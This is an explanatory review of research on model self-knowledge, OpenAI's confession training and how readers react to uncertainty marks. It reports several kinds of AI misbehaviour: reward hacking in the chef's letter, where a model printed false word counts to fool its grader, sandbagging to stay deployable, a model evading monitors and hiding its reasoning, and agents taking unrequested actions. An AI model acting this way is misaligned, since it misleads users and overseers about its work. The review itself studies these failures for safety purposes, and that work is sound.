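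A stray "canoe" should be much easier to spot than a substitution that matters to readers, such as a made-up date. The date fits its sentence, and the only sign that the model guessed may be that it spread its probability across many dates when it chose one. The low flagging rates are therefore discouraging, though Cetoli tested no frontier models.

### Whether a model can tell what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put trivia questions to models and asked, in a separate conversation, whether the model knew each answer. Simple agreement between the two would be misleading. A model that gets 90% of the questions right and always replies "yes" is right about itself 90% of the time, without separating the answers it knows from the ones it doesn't. The researchers therefore calculated

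d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, F is the share of wrongly answered questions that it claimed to know, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the bell curve. A score of 0 means that the claims carry no information, and Park and colleagues treat a score of about 1 as moderate. The values of H and F below follow from their published figures.

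| Model | Claimed to know, when right (H) | Claimed to know, when wrong (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

The claims carry information, but a reader couldn't rely on them. GPT-5.2 claimed to know the answer to 77% of the questions it got wrong.

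The training in the last row makes many copies of a model with small random changes, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best. A copy earns one point for a right answer and another for accurately saying whether it knows the answer. Without the point for right answers, a model could get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and always claiming ignorance. The method raised five small models from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. The gain carried over to other languages and to fictional facts that the researchers had first taught the models, so it probably doesn't come only from recognising familiar kinds of question.

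*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of error that leaves hardly any internal sign. The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts and divided its wrong answers into two groups. In an associated error, the model draws on a real link in its training text. It might give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago because the two names often occur together. In an unassociated error, the model has little information about the person and produces any plausible city. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name in the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

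| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Detection score, across five methods | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refused after training to refuse that kind | 33% | 82% |

The detection score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three of the five methods read the model's internal states, which looked much the same for "Obama was born in Chicago" as for a fact the model recalled correctly. Cheang and colleagues conclude that these states mainly show whether the model is recalling something, true or not.

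After refusal training, the model that learned to refuse 82% of its unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can get a moderate d′ by detecting only the cases where it has nothing to recall. Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's wrong answers overall but about 29% for the most popular subjects, so a missing notice is least reassuring on questions about famous people. Park and colleagues did not divide their errors this way, and Cheang and colleagues did not ask their models for a verbal report, so nobody seems to have tested directly whether the training helps with associated errors, the harder kind. Both studies trained only small models.

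Recognising a name may also mislead a model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes earlier work in which the mechanism that recognises an entity appeared to run separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. If so, a familiar name could make a model less likely to abstain when asked for a birthday it doesn't know.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model has better access to its own knowledge than an outsider does. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on their own behaviour predict their own hypothetical choices better than other models do. It also cites a study in which a predictor trained on the past answers of several models judged correctness about as well as detectors built for one model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. The question matters less to readers than to theory,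 because a warning that a date may be wrong is just as useful if it rests on a general sense of which dates are hard to get right.

### A second output, scored only for honesty

When a model falls short of a request, the evidence is often in the conversation. For example, it may have searched for "used" cars when the user wanted certified ones, or answered a question about an image nobody attached. Reporting such failures depends more on rereading the conversation than on self-knowledge.

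OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to produce such reports. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered a request, a system message (an instruction from the developer, separate from the user's) asked it for a confession with three parts:

1. A list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied.
2. An analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one.
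3. Any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scored the report on how complete its list was, how accurate its analysis was and how well it covered the uncertainties. That score never affected the reward for the answer. A model could therefore earn one reward for an answer that tricked its grader and another for admitting the trick. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where informants can turn themselves in and keep the proceeds.

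The Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter reports that the researchers added this step 25% of the time during otherwise standard reinforcement learning. The newsletter describes the reports as covering breaches of OpenAI's safety policy, but OpenAI's own list also includes ordinary instructions. This difference matters for quotations and dates because a paraphrase in quotation marks doesn't breach a safety policy but does fail an instruction to quote exactly. The statement "I reconstructed this wording from memory" would belong in the third part of the report.

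### The chef's letter

OpenAI's main example is a request for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts "may not be exact". In its answer, it then printed a number after each sentence, as if it had counted.

| Sentence | Required length | Printed label | Words in the English version |
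|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear beloved patrons…" | 12 | (12) | 11 |
| "Yesterday I exchanged…" | 18 | (18) | 19 |
| "The sport is tennis…" | 12 | (12) | 20 |

The published letter is a translation, so the counts in the last column may differ from those in the original. But the model also reported that the first sentence does not seem to have 12 words.

Without the labels, the letter would have been an ordinary failure to follow an instruction, and a user who cared could have counted. The labels state the requested counts instead of the real ones, which makes checking seem unnecessary. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a grader without doing the task. The grader in this experiment was a weaker model that counted badly, so the labels could fool it.

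The confession assesses each instruction separately. It marks the description of the sport as fully compliant and the word counts as not compliant, explaining that the assistant "made an attempt but failed to actually satisfy the counts". This verdict on the letter is accurate but lenient. In the shortened version OpenAI printed, the confession mentions the labels as part of the attempt but not that they were false.

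The confession doesn't change the letter. Unless a product displays the confession, the letter's reader will still see "(12)" after a sentence of a different length. OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, so the departure is marked for the developer but not for the user.

The same experiment provides the strongest evidence for the method. As training went on, the weak grader became worse at detecting wrong word counts in the letters because the model had learned to fool it. That grader also scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

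### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI also tested the model on a range of tasks that it had not trained on, which were meant to provoke invented facts, cheating, ignored instructions and scheming. Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model failed to comply and then did not confess was 4.4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes this as the rate at which the model "broke a rule and then hid it", which a reader could easily take to mean that it hid 4.4% of its failures. The figure is a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess:

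unreported failures = share of responses that fail × share of failures not confessed

The same 4.4% is therefore compatible with very different levels of candour.

| Responses that fail | Failures confessed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 17% | 74% |
| 40% | 89% |

If 17% of responses failed, for example, the model would have confessed to about 74% of its failures, since 0.17 × 0.26 is about 0.044. These failure rates are illustrative. The table shows that a low rate of unreported failure is not enough to judge a reporting method, because a model that rarely failed could get below 4.4% without confessing to anything.

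False confessions also matter, especially outside tests that provoke failure. Suppose the model fails on only 1% of 10,000 everyday questions, confesses 74% of those failures, and wrongly confesses after 5% of its good answers. It would make 74 true confessions and 495 false ones, so only 13% of its confessions would be true. OpenAI says that errors in confessions are typically benign and that the reports are very likely to be accurate. Even so, a false-alarm rate that looks small in a stress test could make confessions tiresome in ordinary use.

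### Why honesty could be the easier strategy

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to fool one grader will usually earn more reward from a second, which grades its confessions, by admitting the trick than by denying it. They accept that the second grader can also be fooled.

In the paper's example, a genuine solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. The trick has a higher expected reward, so training will tend to reinforce it. Suppose the confession's grader would then accept a false denial half the time and an honest admission 90% of the time (the 90% is an assumption added here). With one point for each success, the average rewards are as follows.

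| Strategy | Answer | Confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick the tests, then deny it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Trick the tests, then admit it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| The same, if an admission cancelled the answer's reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last row shows why the rewards have to stay separate. If the model lost its reward for the answer by admitting a shortfall, it would get more reward by denying the shortfall.

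Barak and colleagues argue that an honest admission should be more convincing than a dishonest report, because the model can point to the line of code where it cheated, and a grader can check one line more easily than search a whole program for faults. They add that blatant cheating should be the easiest to confess, because it leaves the clearest evidence.

The argument holds for shortcuts like these, but it applies poorly to gaps in the model's knowledge. When Gemma gives its usual wrong birth year for Harold Urey, there is no suspicious line to point to, and a report that the answer complied would be sincere. Confession training also doesn't require a record of the right answers. OpenAI presents this as an advantage because developers can add confessions to any training task, but it also means that the grader may accept a plausible, false report about a fact that neither model has.

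### Failures that a confession misses

OpenAI's own analysis also found that almost all the unreported failures came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but less so for someone who wants to know whether a date is wrong, because many of the errors that worry her are ones the model hasn't detected.

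A fixed report format also limits what a model reports. Barak and colleagues write that a model might honestly answer the questions they ask but not those "we did not know to ask for". If the model leaves "copy the figures exactly" out of its list of instructions, its analysis of that list may never mention an altered figure in a ledger. The grader scores that list for completeness, which should help with obvious requirements.

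In one test, the model had a reason to sandbag, or deliberately score badly, because a high score would stop its deployment. After training, its confessions reported this behaviour as a failure less often than before. Most of the confessions that didn't were borderline cases, in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to keep its score low enough to be deployed. That admission would be enough for a user who wanted the right answers, but not for a developer looking for the motive.

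Confessions also come after the answer, so by the time one exists, someone may have copied the date or acted on the search result. The status line that Sethi and colleagues required, by contrast, came before the answer and reached the reader with it. OpenAI says that confessions expose bad behaviour but don't prevent it. This is because the trick still earns half a point in the reward table above.

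Developers can also look for undisclosed shortcuts in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In the chef's letter, the reasoning revealed the problem before the confession did. But the reasoning is not a reliable report either. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

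Barak and colleagues compared confessions with chains of thought by giving them to a monitor, a separate program that looks for signs of particular behaviour. In many tests the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, but in some a confession improved the result. They point out that several of these tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which is not the kind of wrongdoing a confession covers. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they may remain useful if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

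### More honest, or more thorough

How much of this candour the training created is debatable. Barak and colleagues compared reports from before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When there was no bad behaviour, the untrained model already gave a suitable report most of the time, and training changed little. When there was bad behaviour, the trained model was more likely to state that an instruction had failed, while the untrained model more often wrote that it was unsure.

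That improvement is useful, but it may not reflect greater honesty. A model that checked its own answers more carefully would also change "I'm not sure whether this complied" to "this did not comply". The tests were meant to provoke bad answers, but they may have given the model little reason to lie about them. A better test would take a model that conceals its shortcuts when asked and check whether confession training stops it from doing so.

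Another possible explanation is that the model learned to produce what its grader rewards, such as long lists of faults. Barak and colleagues' method partly addresses this, because they used a separate judge for the comparison, gave it a definition of the specific bad behaviour in each test, and chose tests unlike the training tasks. A habit of listing more faults could still raise the number of correct confessions by accident, but it should also raise the number of false ones.

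The word-count experiment is harder to explain away because the model's confessions improved while it was learning to cheat. A matching run without confession training would show how much of the improvement came from that training and how much from the cheating becoming more obvious.

According to the newsletter, the trained GPT-5 was much more likely than the default to confess. Its graph compares the violations the model admits in its answer with those it admits in the report afterwards. Part of that difference may come simply from asking the model for a report. If so, users of existing models might benefit from asking "Which of my instructions did you not follow?" without waiting for new training, though the evidence covers only one model.

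The newsletter's main warning is that if developers punish a model for what it confesses, training can favour models that behave badly and conceal it just as easily as models that behave well and report honestly. Keeping the two rewards separate avoids this during confession training, but the same pressure would return if a developer later used the confessions to select or retrain models.

Barak and colleagues want to test whether a model's reports of shortcomings are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's. This experiment could connect confessions to the earlier question of self-knowledge, because the confessing model has access to the internal computation behind its own answer, which an outside monitor lacks. If the reports are equally accurate for both, a confession is essentially a careful review of the text, and a different model could write it.

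### Released models

It is unclear whether any model on the market has had this training. OpenAI called the December 2025 work a proof of concept, and in January Barak and colleagues were still looking forward to testing it at larger scale. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the company's flagship model, lists automated monitoring of the model's actions and reasoning but does not mention confessions.

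According to the overview, Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what appears there, which makes a model's reports of its own shortcomings more valuable. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and concludes that developers need ways of checking models beyond reading their reasoning.

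The figures on ordinary shortcuts in the two latest cards mostly concern what the models did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, for example by taking actions nobody requested, though it still did so rarely. In a test of whether models avoid overwriting the user's changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, down from 0.88 for GPT-5.5.

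Like DELEGATE-52's scores, these figures don't show how often the model told the user what it had done. The older GPT-5 card came closer to measuring disclosure by counting deceptive replies to impossible coding tasks. The newsletter's graph suggests a fuller measure because it separates violations a model discloses in its answer, where the user can see them, from those it discloses only when asked for a report.

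## How readers respond to marks of uncertainty

A warning in an answer helps only if readers notice it and act on it, for example by opening a source. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this, in which 404 people in the United States each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions.

Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional "AI system A". The researchers had copied these answers, with small changes, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of them were wrong. The first group saw the answers without hedges. For the second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and for the third, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group saw no AI answers. All four groups could search the web. The researchers assigned the hedges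 at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

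Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges made a statistically clear difference on all four measures, while impersonal hedges made no clear difference on any. This doesn't prove that first-person wording works better, because the two kinds of hedge differed clearly from each other only in how willing people were to use the system. People without the system gave the most correct answers, which is less surprising given that half of the system's answers were wrong.

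### Doubt about one answer or about all of them

An exploratory analysis in the same study separated the questions the system got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

| Group and type of answer | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
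| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the impersonal group did no better than people who never saw hedges. The first-person group still did better, so part of its advantage probably came from general distrust of the system. Its members were also more likely to attribute the uncertainty to the system's own limitations (20.7%, against 7.4% in the impersonal group). A reader deciding which of several dates to look up needs to doubt particular answers rather than the system as a whole, and the impersonal wording was at least as good for that purpose.

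The same figures give a rough idea of when a hedge helps readers. A first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 when the system was wrong, so it helps on average when the chance that an answer is right is below 8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 3.0), or about 74%. For an impersonal hedge, the limit is 15.2 ÷ (15.2 + 11.7), or about 57%. These limits come from only eight questions, but they suggest that a very accurate system would make its readers less accurate by hedging every answer.

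The choice of phrase also affects how often readers rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for both "It's most likely" and "I am sure it's", and 96% for "I am certain it's". These readers therefore treated "most likely" as no weaker than "sure". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. Still, if a model is trained to write "likely" when its confidence is between 0.55 and 0.70, readers may take its answers as much more certain than that.

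### Later experiments

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) repeated much of this design with 192 people and answers from GPT-4o-mini. It replaced the hedges with three displays of the model's uncertainty: a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and red shading behind individual words. Participants saw one of these displays or none.

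None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. This may be partly because nobody had calibrated the model's scores. There was also less overreliance to correct, since participants without a display accepted about half of the wrong answers, compared with two-thirds in the 2024 experiment. People may have become warier of chatbots, although the newer study also recruited only university graduates.

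The diagram had the unwanted effect of making participants check answers less often. Those who saw it opened the linked sources for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram in place of an outside check. The diagram showed arguments for and against the answer as well as the scores, so the layout alone may have made the answer look thoroughly examined.

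*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots carried a mark of high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, which is still well above the middle of the scale. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of mark no longer made a clear difference to their trust. Because they only rated a screenshot, the experiment can't show whether a warning would have led them to check the answer.

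Readers who believe a confidence score still can't tell from it which answers are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions.

These results make the improvement that Kim and colleagues found look less general. It may depend on hedges being expressed in words, on the system often being wrong, or on readers trusting the system at first.

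### Highlighting improbable words

Highlighting is meant to show readers which part of an answer to check. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested it on 30 programmers, who corrected faulty code written by OpenAI's Codex model in three tasks of up to ten minutes each. In one task, the code had no highlights. In another, the highlights marked tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and in the other, they marked tokens that a programmer would probably need to change.

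Low probability is a poor guide to error because a model often has several good ways to continue. A new variable could be called "total", "count" or "result", and each name gets only part of the probability, even though none is wrong. In one example, the code contained "1" where it needed "−1". The probability method highlighted the function's name, which was correct, while the other method highlighted the mistake.

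| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| The same tokens changed without highlights | | 23.2% | 46.5% |

The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, but the last two rows are more informative. Highlighting improbable tokens hardly affected what programmers changed, whereas the other highlights drew their attention to places that needed work.

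The successful method had a large advantage, however, because it used something close to an answer key. The researchers had paid nine other programmers to fix code from the same set of tasks, and highlighted whatever at least four of the six who worked on a task had changed. A commercial tool would have to learn from its users' edits, and it would miss any mistake that users usually overlook.

In ordinary prose, highlighting may mark a harmless adjective but would probably miss an error that the model repeats every time, such as the wrong birth year for Harold Urey. In the 2026 medical experiment, participants who saw improbable words shaded agreed with the model more often than those who saw no shading (73.0% against 67.4%), but they were no more accurate. Seeing a few words in red may have reassured them about the rest.

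Highlights can also mark evidence instead of doubt. In *HoT* (2025), the model tags the facts from the question that it uses in its answer. In a test with 63 students, these highlights helped them check answers faster. But the model chooses the tags itself, and the paper cites earlier research in which poor highlights made readers less accurate.

### Five ways to show a departure

These experiments tested hedges, scores, sources and highlights, but not labels such as "paraphrase" or the signs that editors use. The comparison here is therefore based on how each format works, not on measured responses. Suppose a town's spokesperson says that the council "has no money for repairs", and a model writes that the council can't afford them.

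| Format | What the reader learns | Who or what generates it | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the answer ("These aren't her exact words") | The kind of departure, and the reason if the sentence gives one | The model | Remains only if the person copies that sentence too |
| Highlighted text | Where the doubt lies, but not what kind it is | Software, using probabilities or a second model | Disappears in plain text, may survive a formatted paste |
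| Label ("paraphrase", "approximate") | The kind of departure | The model, or software that compares the answer with a source | Remains if it is part of the text, but not if the interface draws it beside the text |
| Editorial signs (brackets, ellipsis, "[illegible]") | Where words are different, absent or unreadable | The model, a human editor, or software that has the source | Remain, unless someone tidies them away |
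| Separate report | Every departure it lists, with reasons | The model or a second model | Usually stays behind |

Editorial signs are the most likely to survive copying because they are ordinary characters inside the quotation, but they also convey the least information. The ellipsis in "The council has … money for repairs" correctly marks where "no" was left out, but the omission reverses the meaning. "[illegible]" makes sense when a model is transcribing a scanned letter, but not when it is quoting from memory, because it has no page to read.

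A separate sentence can explain much more than a brief mark of uncertainty, but readers can easily omit it when they copy the claim, as may have happened with ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's post. They are less likely to omit the notice if it is in the same sentence as the claim, as in "The spokesperson said, in roughly these words, that the council can't afford repairs."

A separate report, such as one of OpenAI's confessions, has room for everything but is the furthest from the words it describes.

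Readers disagree about whether models should express confidence as a percentage. Most of the eight chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because percentages seemed more exact. Nearly all the programmers in the highlighting study rejected percentages as meaningless without context. In the screenshot experiment, percentages drew slightly less initial trust than plain labels.

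### Too many warnings

One programmer recalled that the version marking improbable tokens had a highlight every two or three lines, and said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Some participants in the medical study also called the red shading "visual noise", although they could raise the threshold so that only the most doubtful words stayed red. An adjustable threshold, which several of the programmers had asked for, therefore doesn't stop some readers from seeing the marks as noise.

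The programmers suggested marking whole lines or blocks of code instead of single tokens. They also preferred a tool that withheld a very doubtful suggestion to one that covered it in highlights. A model unsure of a full date could similarly give only the year. The quality of the marks probably matters as much as their number, since programmers changed about a quarter of the highlighted tokens under one highlighting method and about two-thirds under the other. Readers have a reason to keep checking warnings when most of them point to a real problem.

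None of these experiments took participants much more than an hour, and the median participant in the 2024 study finished in about 20 minutes. The experiments show that people can tire of marks quickly, but they didn't test months of daily use, after which people may stop noticing even a good warning.

### Preferring the confident answer

The first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal". A developer who judges products by how much people like them would have a reason to remove such hedges. The impersonal hedges didn't make people less willing to use the system, so a developer may not always have to choose between honesty and popularity.

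In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a health question. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways they checked an answer. The most common was looking for more information online.

Readers can lose trust after a confident mistake. When people in the screenshot experiment learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence mark and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Trust in the high-confidence answers started higher and so had further to fall, which may explain part of this gap. Whether the answer was right mattered far more than the confidence mark. Trust rose by 0.45 points after correct answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones.

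Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious marks may be preferable. That would suit readers who eventually discover mistakes. But outside an experiment, someone who copies a wrong birth year may never discover the error and so keep trusting the confident chatbot.

### Text without a mark

Readers may assume that passages not marked as uncertain are correct. One programmer said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted," and several others also took unhighlighted code to be correct. *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for each passage of an answer, warns about the same inference and says it is most dangerous when a model repeats the same false claim in every sample.

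The evidence that this inference leads to more mistakes is weaker. In the 2024 experiment, people who saw impersonal hedges on some answers accepted unhedged wrong answers about as often as people who saw no hedges. In one of the coding tasks, removing a highlighted "0" was enough to pass the tests but left a special case unhandled. Three of the nine programmers with that highlight submitted the incomplete code, as did two of the eleven without highlights. Those three finished sooner on average, which may mean they trusted the highlight too much, but there were far too few programmers to tell.

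Highlighting could not reveal the missing code because it can only mark text that is present. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose margin notes beside lines where something may be missing. Such notes could also show that a summary has left out a claim, if the software kept a record of that claim.

A positive mark can also mislead. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought "very confident" meant that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. The researchers recommend stating what a score measures and what it is based on. *SpanUQ* advises designers to say plainly that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and to avoid colours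 or symbols that make unmarked text look verified.

An interface could also reverse the convention by marking only the text that software has checked, such as quotations copied from the source. Readers could then correctly assume that marked text has been checked and unmarked text hasn't.
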